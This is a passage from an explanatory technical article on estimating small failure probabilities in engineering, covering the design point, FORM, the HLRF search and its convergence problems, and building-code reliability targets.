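# Design-point methods for small failure probabilities: FORM, SORM and importance sampling

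## Why are small failure probabilities hard to compute?

Design-point methods estimate the probability that an engineered system will fail when failure is very rare, say once in a thousand cases or once in several million. The engineer first looks for the design point, which is the most likely combination of circumstances under which the system fails, and then concentrates on the region around it. The first-order and second-order reliability methods (FORM and SORM) replace the boundary between safe and failing circumstances with a simpler surface that touches it at the design point, flat in FORM and curved in SORM, and calculate the probability from that surface. Importance sampling instead runs random trials, places most of them where failures are likely, and corrects the count afterwards.

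The methods come from civil engineering and are based on a measure of safety that Hasofer and Lind (1974) introduced in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*. Researchers completed the theory of FORM and SORM in the 1980s, and two 1983 papers introduced importance sampling to the field, according to Vořechovský (2022) in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) notes that FORM and SORM are still widely used. Der Kiureghian points out in *Structural and System Reliability* that the methods apply to any problem that fits the framework below.

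### Limit-state function and failure region

Take a beam that can carry a load of at most R, its resistance, and that has to carry a load S. Both are uncertain. The beam fails when the load reaches the resistance, so the difference

G = R − S

is positive when the beam is safe and zero or negative when it fails. A function of the uncertain inputs with this property is a limit-state function. The inputs for which G is zero or negative make up the failure region, and the boundary G = 0 is the limit-state surface. Sudret (2012), in *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification*, uses the same signs. Some authors reverse them: Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, count values of zero or above as failure, so a formula borrowed from their paper needs its signs changed first.

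In practice G is often the output of a large computer simulation and rarely a subtraction. The engineer has to run the simulation to learn the value of G at each input. Sudret assumes that the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so all the randomness is in the inputs.

Write x for the list of uncertain inputs and f(x) for their joint probability density. The failure probability is the integral of that density over the failure region:

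p = P(G ≤ 0) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with G(x) ≤ 0.

It always refers to some period, such as a year or the life of the structure.

For the beam, the integral has an exact answer if R and S are independent and normally distributed. Suppose the resistance has mean 50 kilonewtons and standard deviation 4, and the load has mean 35 and standard deviation 3. The difference R − S is then normal, with mean 15 and standard deviation √(4² + 3²) = 5. The beam fails when this difference is at least three standard deviations below its mean, which has probability Φ(−3) = 0.00135, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

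Other distributions and nonlinear limit-state functions usually leave no closed formula, and because G is known only point by point, we cannot write down the limits of the integral. Adding up the density on a grid works for a handful of inputs. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, puts the limit at about seven to ten variables, even for a limit-state function simple enough to write in one line. A grid with 20 points along each of ten axes has about 10 trillion points.

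### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious alternative is plain Monte Carlo, which draws N sets of inputs at random from f, runs the simulation on each, and estimates p as the fraction of runs that fail. It assumes nothing about the shape of the failure region, and its accuracy for a given N does not depend on the number of input variables. However, it needs many runs when p is small.

Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. One score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent scores therefore has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. An error of 0.001 is negligible if p is one half and ruinous if p is 0.001, so what matters is the error relative to p. Dividing the standard deviation of the estimate by p gives its coefficient of variation:

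δ = √((1 − p)/(Np)), and hence N = (1 − p)/(pδ²).

For the beam, with p = 0.00135 and a target error δ of 5%, N is about 296,000. The next case uses a stronger beam and keeps everything else the same.

| Mean resistance (kN) | Mean margin, in standard deviations | Failure probability | Runs for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 | 0.0228 | 17,200 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.00135 | 296,000 |
| 55 | 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.6 million |
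| 60 | 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 billion |

Raising the mean resistance by a fifth, from 50 to 60, multiplies the number of runs by about 4,700. For small p the formula reduces to Np ≈ 1/δ², so an error of 5% requires about 400 observed failures whatever the value of p, and observing that many takes more runs when p is smaller. Engineers often accept an error of 10%, which requires 100 failures. This leads to a rule of thumb that Sudret gives and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) repeats: estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, gives 10⁻⁶ as the typical order of magnitude for failure probabilities in structural work, which by this rule requires about a hundred million runs.

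Whether that is a problem depends on how long each run takes. For the beam, a run is one subtraction, and a laptop can easily do a hundred million of them. But Sudret notes that a detailed structural model can take hours or days per run. At one hour each, 1.4 billion runs would take about 159,000 years, or 159 years on a thousand machines in parallel. Stopping early does not help much, because if p is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, a batch of a million runs contains no failures about three times in four, and the estimate is then zero.

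Plain Monte Carlo needs many runs partly because it uses only the sign of G from each one. A run with a margin of 0.1 kilonewtons and a run with a margin of 30 kilonewtons both count as "safe", although the first is better evidence of where failures lie. Design-point methods use the values of G, and usually its gradient, to find where the failure region begins.

### Standard normal space and the design point

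"Where" needs a map on which distance means something. Kilonewtons of load and millimetres of thickness have no common scale, so engineers first convert the inputs to standard normal space. In these coordinates, written u, every input is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For an input that is already normal, u is the number of standard deviations by which it departs from its mean; other distributions need a less simple transformation. For the first beam, R = 50 + 4u₁ and S = 35 + 3u₂, so that

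G(u) = 15 + 4u₁ − 3u₂.

The origin stands for the wholly average case, a beam of mean resistance under the mean load.

The advantage of these coordinates is a symmetry. Each has a density proportional to exp(−u²/2), the familiar bell curve. Because the coordinates are independent, their joint density is the product of the separate bell curves, and multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents. The sum u₁² + u₂² + … is, by Pythagoras, the squared distance from the origin, ‖u‖². With n inputs the joint density is therefore

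φ(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2).

Direction has dropped out. All points at the same distance from the origin are equally likely, and likelihood falls steeply as distance grows: at distance 4 the density is 33 times lower than at distance 3. So if the origin itself is safe, the failing point closest to the origin is also the failing point with the highest density. That point is the design point u*, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β:

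u* = the point with the smallest ‖u‖ among all u with G(u) ≤ 0, and β = ‖u*‖.

For the beam, the limit-state surface is the straight line 15 + 4u₁ − 3u₂ = 0. Its closest point to the origin is (−2.4, 1.8), at distance 3. In the original units, the resistance and the load are both 40.4 kilonewtons at this point, which means a rather weak beam under a rather heavy load. The beam could also fail under an average load if its resistance fell to 35 kilonewtons, but that point lies at distance 3.75, where the probability density is nearly 13 times lower than at the closest point.

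The literature has many names for u*. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) calls it the "most probable failure point", often shortened to "most probable point" or MPP. Vrouwenvelder calls it the "beta point", and Vořechovský also uses "most central failure point" and "nearest failure point". People who test autonomous systems use much the same idea in "most likely failure analysis", which the Stanford AI Lab describes as a search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure.

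Vořechovský warns that the design point may not be the most probable failure in the original units when the inputs are not normal, because the transformation can distort the densities. As a single point, it also has a density but no probability of its own. How much of p lies around it depends on the shape of the failure region and the number of inputs. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, stress that because the point lies on the boundary, it describes how a system most easily enters failure, which may be a poor guide to how severe the typical failure is. They show that equal probabilities can go with different kinds of failure by giving a structure of lognormal resistance two different load distributions, both calibrated to a failure probability of 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

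As Köhler remarks, a limit-state surface does not determine a unique limit-state function G. For example, R − S, R/S − 1 and ln R − ln S all change sign where R = S. Choosing among them does not affect the failure probability or the design point, which depend only on where G changes sign. Hasofer and Lind designed their reliability index to be invariant to this choice, which earlier indices were not.

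### The importance sampling identity

A simulation does not have to draw its inputs from their true distribution. Suppose that certain failing inputs have a combined true probability of 1 in 1,000, and the analyst samples them in half of all runs. These runs are then over-represented by a factor of 500, so counting each one as 1/500 of a failure instead of 1 corrects the estimate.

Importance sampling is this correction in general form. Let q be the density from which the analyst actually draws, the proposal density, and let 1[G(u) ≤ 0] equal 1 for failing inputs and 0 for safe ones. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged:

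p = ∫ 1[G(u) ≤ 0] φ(u) du = ∫ 1[G(u) ≤ 0] (φ(u)/q(u)) q(u) du.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. The estimate of p is therefore the sum of the importance weights φ(u)/q(u) over the runs that failed, divided by the total number of runs. On average the estimate equals p, provided that q is positive wherever a failure can occur. If q is zero in part of the failure region, the estimate omits that part. The choice of q also affects the scatter of the estimate, and a bad choice can make the scatter larger than with plain Monte Carlo.

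There is a best possible choice. Let q be the true density cut down to the failure region and rescaled so that it integrates to 1:

q*(u) = 1[G(u) ≤ 0] φ(u)/p.

Every draw from q* is a failure and has the same weight, φ(u)/q*(u) = p, so the estimator has zero variance and a single draw gives p exactly.

Computing a weight requires dividing by q*, which contains p, the probability being estimated. Drawing from q* is also difficult, because it requires knowing which inputs fail. Kinnear and DiazDelaO note that it generally takes a Markov chain, a sampler that moves through the space in small random steps. The chain can run without p, but the weights still can't be computed without it. Even so, q* is a useful guide for choosing a proposal. It is zero on safe inputs, and inside the failure region it is highest where φ is highest, at the design point, which is the argument for centring proposals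 there.

### A running example

The beam has a straight limit-state surface, and on straight surfaces the methods have little chance to go wrong. One more term is enough to bend it. The standard test case from here on has two inputs, already in standard normal space:

G(u) = 3 + (κ/2)u₁² − u₂.

The system fails when u₂ reaches 3 + (κ/2)u₁². At the origin, which represents the average case, G = 3, so the system is safe. The surface G = 0 passes through (0, 3), and κ is its curvature there, positive when the surface bends away from the origin. The sign of κ determines whether the system fails at (1, 3). With κ = 0.5 it is safe, since G = 0.25, and with κ = −0.2 it fails, since G = −0.1.

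To confirm that (0, 3) is the design point, take any point on the surface and compute its squared distance from the origin:

u₁² + (3 + (κ/2)u₁²)² = 9 + (1 + 3κ)u₁² + (κ²/4)u₁⁴.

This is smallest at u₁ = 0 as long as 1 + 3κ ≥ 0, so for every κ ≥ −1/3 the design point is (0, 3) and β = 3. At κ = −1/3, the surface has the same curvature at (0, 3) as the circle of radius 3 around the origin. Below that value, it passes inside the circle, and points on either side of (0, 3) are closer to the origin.

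The failure probability changes with κ. With κ = 0, the surface is the straight line u₂ = 3 and p is Φ(−3) = 0.00135, the same as for the first beam. A positive κ removes part of the failure region above that line and makes p smaller, while a negative κ adds to the region and makes p larger.

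## What does the first-order reliability method calculate?

The first-order reliability method (FORM) calculates β, the distance from the origin to the design point, and gives Φ(−β) as the failure probability. Before 1974, engineers used a simpler index that needed no design point, and a defect in that index explains why β is defined as a distance.

### Cornell's index

In *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, Cornell (1969) proposed a framework for building codes that needed only the mean and standard deviation of each uncertain quantity. Its safety index is the mean of the margin G divided by the standard deviation of G. For the beam with mean resistance 50 kilonewtons and mean load 35 kilonewtons, the margin has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, so the index is 3.

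The mean and standard deviation of a difference are easy to calculate, but those of a ratio or a logarithm are not. Engineers therefore replaced G by its tangent at the mean values of the inputs. For independent inputs with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, this gives

mean of G ≈ G(μ₁, μ₂, …), variance of G ≈ Σ (∂G/∂xᵢ)² σᵢ²,

with the derivatives taken at the means. Ang and Cornell completed this version of the method in *Reliability Bases of Structural Safety and Design* (1974).

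The trouble is that equivalent limit-state functions can have different indices, as four of them for the beam show.

| Limit-state function | Value at the means | Standard deviation | Index | Φ(−index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R − S | 15 | 5 | 3.00 | 0.00135 |
| ln R − ln S | 0.3567 | 0.1172 | 3.04 | 0.00117 |
| R/S − 1 | 0.4286 | 0.1675 | 2.56 | 0.0053 |
| 1 − S/R | 0.3000 | 0.0821 | 3.66 | 0.00013 |

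The beam is the same in every row, yet the implied failure probabilities differ by a factor of about 40. Song's *Topics in Structural Reliability* gives a similar example with two correlated inputs. The index is 1.81 when the limit-state function is written as X₁² + 3X₂ and 2.62 when that function is divided by X₁², corresponding to failure probabilities of 0.0351 and 0.0044. Der Kiureghian writes that Ang and Cornell acknowledged the problem in a discussion at the end of their paper.

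The cause is the place where the method takes the tangent. All four functions in the table are R − S multiplied by some positive function h; for R/S − 1, for instance, h is 1/S. The product rule gives

∇(hG) = h∇G + G∇h.

At the means, G is 15, so the second term changes the direction of the gradient and tilts the tangent. On the limit-state surface, G is zero and the second term vanishes, so multiplying by h changes only the gradient's length. The tangent plane to the surface is therefore the same for every h.

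### Measuring the distance to the surface

Hasofer and Lind removed the defect by measuring how far the surface is from the means, in units of standard deviation. All four functions in the table are zero on the same line, at distance 3 from the origin, so they all have β = 3. If the average system already fails, the origin lies inside the failure region and β is negative by convention.

Like Cornell's, the 1974 index was still a second-moment index, which means it used only means, variances and covariances, not the full distributions. Engineers could use it to rank two designs, but they had to make an assumption about the distributions to convert it into a probability.

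### From a distance to a probability

FORM makes that assumption explicit. OpenTURNS's *FORM*, the documentation of an open-source software library, divides the method into three steps: transform the inputs to standard normal space, find the design point u*, and replace the limit-state surface by its tangent plane there. Let α be the vector of length 1 that points from the origin towards u*, so that u* = βα. The tangent plane consists of the points with α·u = β, and FORM treats everything on or beyond it as failure:

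p ≈ P(α·u ≥ β).

To calculate this probability, rotate the coordinate axes until the first one points along α. The joint density of the inputs depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves distances unchanged. The new coordinates v₁, v₂, …, vₙ are therefore again independent standard normal variables. In these coordinates the condition α·u ≥ β becomes v₁ ≥ β. The other coordinates can take any value, so they integrate to 1 and drop out, leaving

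P(v₁ ≥ β) = Φ(−β).

The first-order reliability method reduces an integral over n dimensions to a single value of the normal distribution function. Neither the number of inputs nor the direction of the design point appears in the result.

The calculation is exact once the limit-state surface has been replaced by its tangent plane, so Φ(−β) is the true failure probability if the surface is flat in standard normal space. This is the case when the inputs are jointly normal and the surface is flat in the original units. In the running example, the tangent at (0, 3) is the line u₂ = 3 for every κ, so FORM always gives 0.00135, which is exact only for κ = 0.

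### Inputs that are not normal or not independent

Real inputs are seldom normal. The transformation converts an independent input x with cumulative distribution function F to the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability, u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)). A load exceeded in only one year in a thousand becomes u = 3.09, because a standard normal variable has the same probability of exceeding 3.09.

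Dependent inputs need more work. The Rosenblatt transformation takes them one at a time. It converts the first input by its own distribution and each later input by its distribution conditional on the values of those before it:

u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)), u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁)), and so on.

*Non-Normal Dependent Vectors in Structural Safety* (Hohenbichler and Rackwitz, 1981) points out that this transformation requires the joint distribution function of the inputs or a suitable set of conditional ones. Engineers rarely have either. The result can also depend on the order of the inputs. Reordering them does not change the true probability, but it can change the shape of the surface in u and therefore β.

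The Nataf transformation needs much less information, only each input's own distribution and the correlations between inputs. It converts each input to a normal variable zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)) and then, under the assumption that the zᵢ are jointly normal, removes their correlation by a linear change of coordinates. Because the conversion distorts correlations, the engineer must find the correlation between the zᵢ that reproduces the observed correlation between the xᵢ. For two lognormal inputs whose standard deviations equal their means, an observed correlation of 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.585 between the normal variables.

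The Nataf transformation assumes that the zᵢ are jointly normal, which cannot be confirmed from the correlations. Under joint normality, extreme values of two imperfectly correlated inputs become almost independent far enough out in the tails. If storms bring extreme wind and extreme waves together more often than joint normality implies, the transformation underestimates the probability of the combination.

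Either transformation can make a flat surface curved. The beam's surface R = S is a straight line in kilonewtons. It stays straight in u if both inputs are normal, and also if both are lognormal, because taking logarithms makes the equation linear. If the resistance is lognormal and the load is normal, the line becomes curved and FORM is no longer exact.

The choice of distribution usually matters more than this bend. The next table shows FORM results for two beams when the shape of one distribution is changed at a time and every mean and standard deviation stays the same. The Gumbel distribution in the last row has a long upper tail. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) uses it for the highest wind and snow loads of a year.

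| Assumed distributions | β, mean resistance 50 kN | Φ(−β) | β, mean resistance 60 kN | Φ(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 3.00 | 0.00135 | 5.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lognormal resistance, normal load | 3.15 | 0.00081 | 5.39 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Normal resistance, Gumbel load | 2.71 | 0.0033 | 3.89 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The estimates agree to within a factor of about four for the weaker beam but span a factor of about 1,500 for the stronger one. A hundred strength tests will often be too few to distinguish a normal resistance from a lognormal one with so little scatter, because hardly any specimens come from the tail. So the rarer the failure, the more its calculated probability depends on a tail that nobody has observed. Der Kiureghian accepts this and treats such a probability as the engineer's degree of belief, given the available data and models.

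### Importance factors

The direction of the design point shows how failure occurs and how much each input matters. For the beam, u* = (−2.4, 1.8) and β = 3, so α = (−0.8, 0.6). The signs mean that the beam fails through low resistance and high load. Since α has length 1, the squares of its components add up to 1. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2018), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, call these squares importance factors. They are 0.64 for the resistance and 0.36 for the load, which are also the inputs' shares of the margin's variance, 16/25 and 9/25.

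An engineer can use the sensitivity factors to decide where better quality control or more data would reduce the failure probability most. Reducing the standard deviation of the resistance from 4 to 3 kilonewtons lowers the failure probability from 0.00135 to 0.00020. The same reduction for the load, from 3 to 2 kilonewtons, lowers it only to 0.00040.

Importance factors describe the tangent plane, however, and can miss an input that matters elsewhere on the surface. In the running example, α is (0, 1) for every κ, so u₁ has an importance factor of zero. But when κ = −0.2 and u₂ = 2.95, changing u₁ from 0 to 1 takes the system from safe to failed. If the inputs are dependent, each uᵢ may also mix several physical quantities, and its importance factor then can't be assigned to any one of them.

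### From β to building codes

Most structural designers never calculate β. They follow codes that prescribe partial safety factors, which multiply the loads and divide the strengths. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads such as wind by 1.50. *Non-linear structural models and the partial safety factor concept* (Teichgräber, Fußeder and colleagues, 2023) describes FORM as the historical basis of this system and notes that its design values should lie close to the FORM design point.

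The beam shows the connection. For normal inputs, the design point in the original units is

xᵢ* = μᵢ + αᵢβσᵢ,

which gives 50 − 0.8 × 3 × 4 = 40.4 for the resistance and 35 + 0.6 × 3 × 3 = 40.4 for the load. A code could reach the same point by dividing the mean resistance by 1.24 and multiplying the mean load by 1.15. Real codes usually start from more cautious values than the mean, such as a strength that 95% of specimens exceed. An input with a larger αᵢ or more relative scatter needs a larger factor, and a higher target β raises all of them.

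Formichi's *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (2025) gives the central target in the Eurocodes as β = 3.8 for a design life of 50 years, though national authorities may set their own. This corresponds to a failure probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 14,000. The target depends on the period, and Teichgräber and colleagues give the corresponding one-year value in the 2002 edition as 4.7. The model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety is less strict. Its *Target Reliability* lists 4.2 for one year in the most common design situation, which allows about ten times the yearly failure probability of the Eurocode value. Its other values range from 3.1, for minor consequences and expensive safety measures, to 4.7, for large consequences and cheap measures.

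Köhler and colleagues checked how well the Eurocode factors meet the target β of 3.8. They calculated β for 810 design cases covering nine combinations of material and type of failure, and weighted the cases by how common they are. The Eurocodes offer three alternative rules for combining loads, and the average β was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48 depending on the rule. Under the rule that averaged 3.74, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of 0.8% and 3 in a million. Separate factors for wind, snow and imposed loads would roughly halve the scatter, but the snow factor would rise from 1.50 to 2.35.

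Formichi quotes three reasons for caution about such a jump from a background report to the Eurocodes: doubts about the theoretical basis, no urgent need given the track record, and the possible economic consequences. Köhler and colleagues likewise treat their absolute values of β as conditional on the assumed distributions, and are more confident in the differences between cases. Formichi and JCSS both state that the targets also exclude gross human error. β is therefore better suited to comparing designs on a common scale than to predicting how many buildings will collapse.

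### No error bound

FORM returns Φ(−β) as the failure probability but gives no estimate of its error. The error comes from the shape of the limit-state surface, so repeating the calculation gives the same error. A Monte Carlo estimate, by contrast, has a coefficient of variation that shrinks with more runs.

Lind (1977) noted that rigorous bounds on the probability follow from a reliability index. One upper bound comes from the distance alone. If β is the shortest distance to failure, every point closer to the origin is safe, so p cannot exceed the probability of landing at distance β or beyond. With two inputs that probability is exp(−β²/2), which for β = 3 is 0.011, about eight times Φ(−3). With ten inputs and the same β it is 0.53, which is useless as a safety guarantee. The distance alone sets no useful lower bound either, because the failure region could be a thin sliver that touches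 u* and contains almost no probability.

In practice, trust in FORM rests on comparisons with known answers. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, compared the index with exact solutions and found extremely good accuracy in their test cases. But problems with exact solutions are likely to have simple limit-state surfaces, so this is weak evidence that FORM is accurate for surfaces that only a large simulation can trace.

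### How bad are the failures?

Even an exact failure probability does not measure how badly the system fails. A beam that is 0.1 kilonewtons too weak counts the same as one that is 10 kilonewtons too weak. Broccardo and Royset propose two further quantities that account for the severity of failure.

The mean failure point describes a typical failure. The average value of G among failing outcomes is negative, and the mean failure point is a central point, weighted by probability, of the surface on which G has that value. Because this point is hard to compute exactly, the suggested approximation is the point on that surface closest to the origin. Finding it requires the same search as for the design point, but with a different level of G. For a flat surface, the mean failure point lies in the same direction as u*, at distance φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density. For the first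 beam, that distance is 3.28, and the resistance there is 1.4 kilonewtons less than the load.

The buffered reliability index summarises severity in one number. It is based on a group of outcomes that starts with the most negative G and adds progressively milder ones, including narrowly safe ones, until the group's average G is zero. The probability of this group is the buffered failure probability p̄, and the index is −Φ⁻¹(p̄). More severe failures take more safe outcomes to balance, so p̄ is larger. For the first beam, p̄ is 0.0035, or 2.6 times the failure probability, and the buffered index is 2.69, compared with an ordinary reliability index of 3.

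Broccardo and Royset calculate both quantities for their two structures, which have equal failure probabilities and an ordinary index of 3.486. The resistance has mean 60 and a standard deviation of 15% of the mean. One load model is lognormal with mean 19.56, and the other is a generalised extreme value distribution with a heavier upper tail.

| Load model | Failure probability | Buffered index | Distance to mean failure point |
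|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.208 | 3.746 |
| Generalised extreme value | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.194 | 3.769 |

The heavier tail makes the typical failure more severe, so the structure with the lognormal load ranks as safer. But the buffered indices, converted back to probabilities, are about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.0 × 10⁻⁴, only 5% apart. A case with a larger gap would better support changing practice.

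*Buffered environmental contours* (2019) also recommends the buffered probability, arguing that FORM and SORM can be too crude and ignore serious risks. Buffering alone does not remove the crudeness, since Broccardo and Royset suggest using a tangent plane to approximate the buffered index too, with the surface shifted towards the safe side.

Both new quantities also lack part of the invariance that Hasofer and Lind achieved. Suppose an engineer multiplies G by ten wherever it is negative. The limit-state surface, the failure probability and β all stay the same, but every failure counts as ten times as severe, so the buffered probability rises. These measures therefore require a G whose size below zero represents actual damage, such as the shortfall in resistance in kilonewtons.

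## How is the design point found?

Once the engineer has β, computing Φ(−β) takes no effort. Nearly all the work in FORM goes into finding the design point, which means solving a constrained minimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u‖² subject to G(u) = 0.

Minimizing half the squared distance gives the same closest point as minimizing the distance itself, and the derivatives are simpler. We only need to search the surface G = 0, because a straight line from a safe origin to any point inside the failure region crosses that surface closer to the origin.

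At the closest point, no small move along the surface shortens the distance to the origin, so the line from the origin meets the surface at a right angle. The gradient ∇G is also perpendicular to the surface, so u and ∇G are parallel:

u + λ∇G(u) = 0, with λ = ‖u‖/‖∇G(u)‖.

This, together with G(u) = 0, is the optimality condition. In the running example, ∇G is (κu₁, −1), and the condition holds at (0, 3) with λ = 3.

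### The HLRF iteration

General-purpose optimisers can solve this problem, but engineers commonly use a short iteration designed for it. Hasofer and Lind proposed it in 1974, and Rackwitz and Fiessler extended it to non-normal inputs in 1978, hence the name HLRF. Each step replaces G by its tangent at the current point u, which turns the surface into a plane, and moves to the point of that plane closest to the origin. For a nearby point w, the tangent gives

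G(w) ≈ G(u) + ∇G(u)·(w − u).

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the plane ∇G·w = ∇G·u − G. Its closest point to the origin lies along the perpendicular, so w = t∇G for some number t, and substitution gives t = (∇G·u − G)/‖∇G‖². The HLRF step is therefore

u_new = [(∇G·u − G)/‖∇G‖²] ∇G.

Each step needs one value of G and one gradient. On a flat surface the first step lands on the design point from any start. For the running example, the formula becomes

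u_new = [(3 − κu₁²/2)/(1 + κ²u₁²)] (−κu₁, 1).

The next table follows the search from (1, 1) for two curvatures.

| Step | κ = 0.2 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−0.56, 2.79) | (−1.25, 1.25) |
| 2 | (0.33, 2.93) | (1.08, 0.87) |
| 3 | (−0.19, 2.98) | (−1.20, 1.11) |
| 4 | (0.12, 2.99) | (1.12, 0.93) |
| 5 | (−0.07, 3.00) | (−1.18, 1.05) |

With κ = 0.2, the search comes within 0.001 of the design point after 14 steps. With κ = 1, it ends up alternating between (−1.155, 1) and (1.155, 1). Both points are safe, with G = 2.67, and lie at distance 1.53 from the origin. A program that stopped after 100 steps and reported that distance as β would give a failure probability of 0.063 instead of 0.00135.

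The formula shows why. When u₁ is small, the factor in square brackets is close to 3, so the new u₁ is about −3κ times the old one. The 3 is β. On any smooth surface, each principal curvature κ at the design point multiplies the error in its own direction by

−βκ.

HLRF converges near the design point if every βκ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. At β = 3, a curvature of κ = 0.2 multiplies the error by −0.6 in each iteration, so the errors shrink. For κ = 1 the factor is −3, and the errors grow until the search falls into the alternation. Surfaces that bend towards the origin don't cause this growth, because κ cannot be below −1/β at a true design point. The condition becomes stricter as failure becomes rarer. For example, HLRF converges with a curvature of 0.25 at β = 3 but not at β = 5. Ghorbanzadeh, Homami and Shahrouzi (2023) note in *A trust-region sequential quadratic programming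 with new simple filter* that the iteration can also become chaotic on strongly curved surfaces.

A lucky starting point can hide the problem. From the origin, HLRF reaches (0, 3) in one step for every κ, because u₁ is already 0 and there is no error to multiply. Santos, Matioli and Beck (2012), in *New Optimization Algorithms for Structural Reliability Analysis*, ran several algorithms on 25 test problems, including two that differ only in one mean. Both have the limit-state function X₁³ + X₂³ − 18 and normal inputs with standard deviation 5. When both means are 10, the start is lucky and HLRF converges from the means in seven steps, although βκ is about 7.6. When one mean is 9.9 instead, HLRF has not converged after 100 steps and returns a β of 1.17, while the correct value is 2.23.

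### Shorter steps

One repair is to go only part of the way. If the search covers a fraction s of each HLRF step, the error factor becomes

1 − s(1 + βκ).

With βκ = 3, a full step gives −3, a half step gives −1 and a quarter step gives 0. But the engineer does not know κ in advance, so the algorithm needs another way to choose s.

Zhang and Der Kiureghian (1995), in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, use a merit function, a single score for the two aims of being close to the origin and being on the surface:

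m(u) = ½‖u‖² + c|G(u)|, with c > ‖u‖/‖∇G(u)‖.

Their algorithm, improved HLRF, tries the full step first and keeps shortening it until m has fallen by a sufficient amount. This always works eventually if m slopes downwards in the direction of the HLRF step, d = u_new − u. That slope is

∇m·d = −(‖u‖² − (u·∇G)²/‖∇G‖²) − |G| (c ± u·∇G/‖∇G‖²),

where ± stands for the sign of G. The first bracket cannot be negative, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second is positive because c exceeds ‖u‖/‖∇G‖. So m decreases for a short enough step, unless u already satisfies the optimality condition.

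In the running example with κ = 1 and c = 4, the merit at (1, 1) is 11. The full step to (−1.25, 1.25) would raise it to 11.7, so the algorithm rejects that step and tries half of it, which leads to (−0.125, 1.125) and a merit of 8.2. After six accepted steps, the search is at (0.004, 3.000) and has computed 12 values of G and six gradients.

Zhang and Der Kiureghian compared their algorithm with an older variant by Liu and Der Kiureghian, whose merit function requires the gradient at every trial point. One test used an elastic plate with 20 random variables describing its stiffness. The new algorithm took three steps and needed eight values of G and four gradients, while the older one took 16 steps and needed 21 of each. If every gradient had required 20 extra simulation runs, the new algorithm would have used 88 runs in total and the older one 441. On a four-variable problem where plain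 HLRF fails, the new algorithm needed slightly more values of G than the older one (17 compared with 15) but only seven gradients compared with 15.

The larger comparison by Santos and colleagues also included their own variant, with a smooth merit function and a stricter rule for the step length. By their count, plain HLRF solved 72% of the 25 problems, improved HLRF 88% and the new variant 92%. Plain HLRF was usually the cheapest when it converged. Five of the problems show the range:

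| Problem | HLRF: β (values of G) | Improved HLRF | Santos and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building frame, 21 inputs | 2.67 (4) | 2.67 (7) | 2.67 (12) |
| Sum of cubes, means 10 and 9.9 | 1.17 (100) | 2.23 (133) | 2.23 (133) |
| Sum of fourth powers | 0.99 (100) | 2.37 (196) | 2.37 (276) |
| Quadratic, four inputs | 1.16 (100) | 1.37 (30) | 1.37 (42) |
| Linear with a small ripple | 2.35 (100) | 2.35 (97,175) | 2.35 (2,022) |

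The last row matters most for simulations. Its limit-state function is linear apart from the term 0.001 Σ sin(100Xᵢ), which changes G by at most 0.006 but changes each component of the gradient by up to 0.1. Improved HLRF reached almost the right answer, then used nearly a hundred thousand evaluations in attempts to satisfy its stopping rule. Numerical noise in a simulation can have the same effect.

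### Sequential quadratic programming

HLRF jumps because it ignores curvature, which sequential quadratic programming (SQP) takes into account. The gradient of the combined function ½‖u‖² + λG(u) is zero at the design point. In the running example, λ is 3 there and the function's second derivative in the u₁ direction is 1 + 3κ. HLRF in effect uses 1 instead, so a single step corrects 1 + 3κ times the error and leaves −3κ times the error. SQP includes the 3κ term, so near the solution this error almost disappears. Exact second derivatives take a lot of computation, so practical programs estimate them from how the gradient changes between steps.

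Liu and Der Kiureghian found in an early comparison, summarised by Santos and colleagues, that SQP and the older modified HLRF were more efficient than two other general optimisers. Ghorbanzadeh and colleagues tested an SQP method that also limits the length of each step. It found the design point of one strongly curved function of two variables, at β = 2.879, while two recent relatives of HLRF failed. For the same function, Ghorbanzadeh and colleagues cite 2,852 evaluations for improved HLRF and 302 for a method that damps the oscillation. A method proven to converge can therefore still need many evaluations, even with two inputs.

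### What a gradient costs

All these methods need ∇G. The simplest way to get it is by finite differences, which means changing one input slightly, rerunning the simulation and dividing the change in G by the change in the input. With n inputs, each gradient takes n extra runs. The change in the input must be small enough to limit the error from curvature in G, but large enough that numerical noise doesn't dominate the result.

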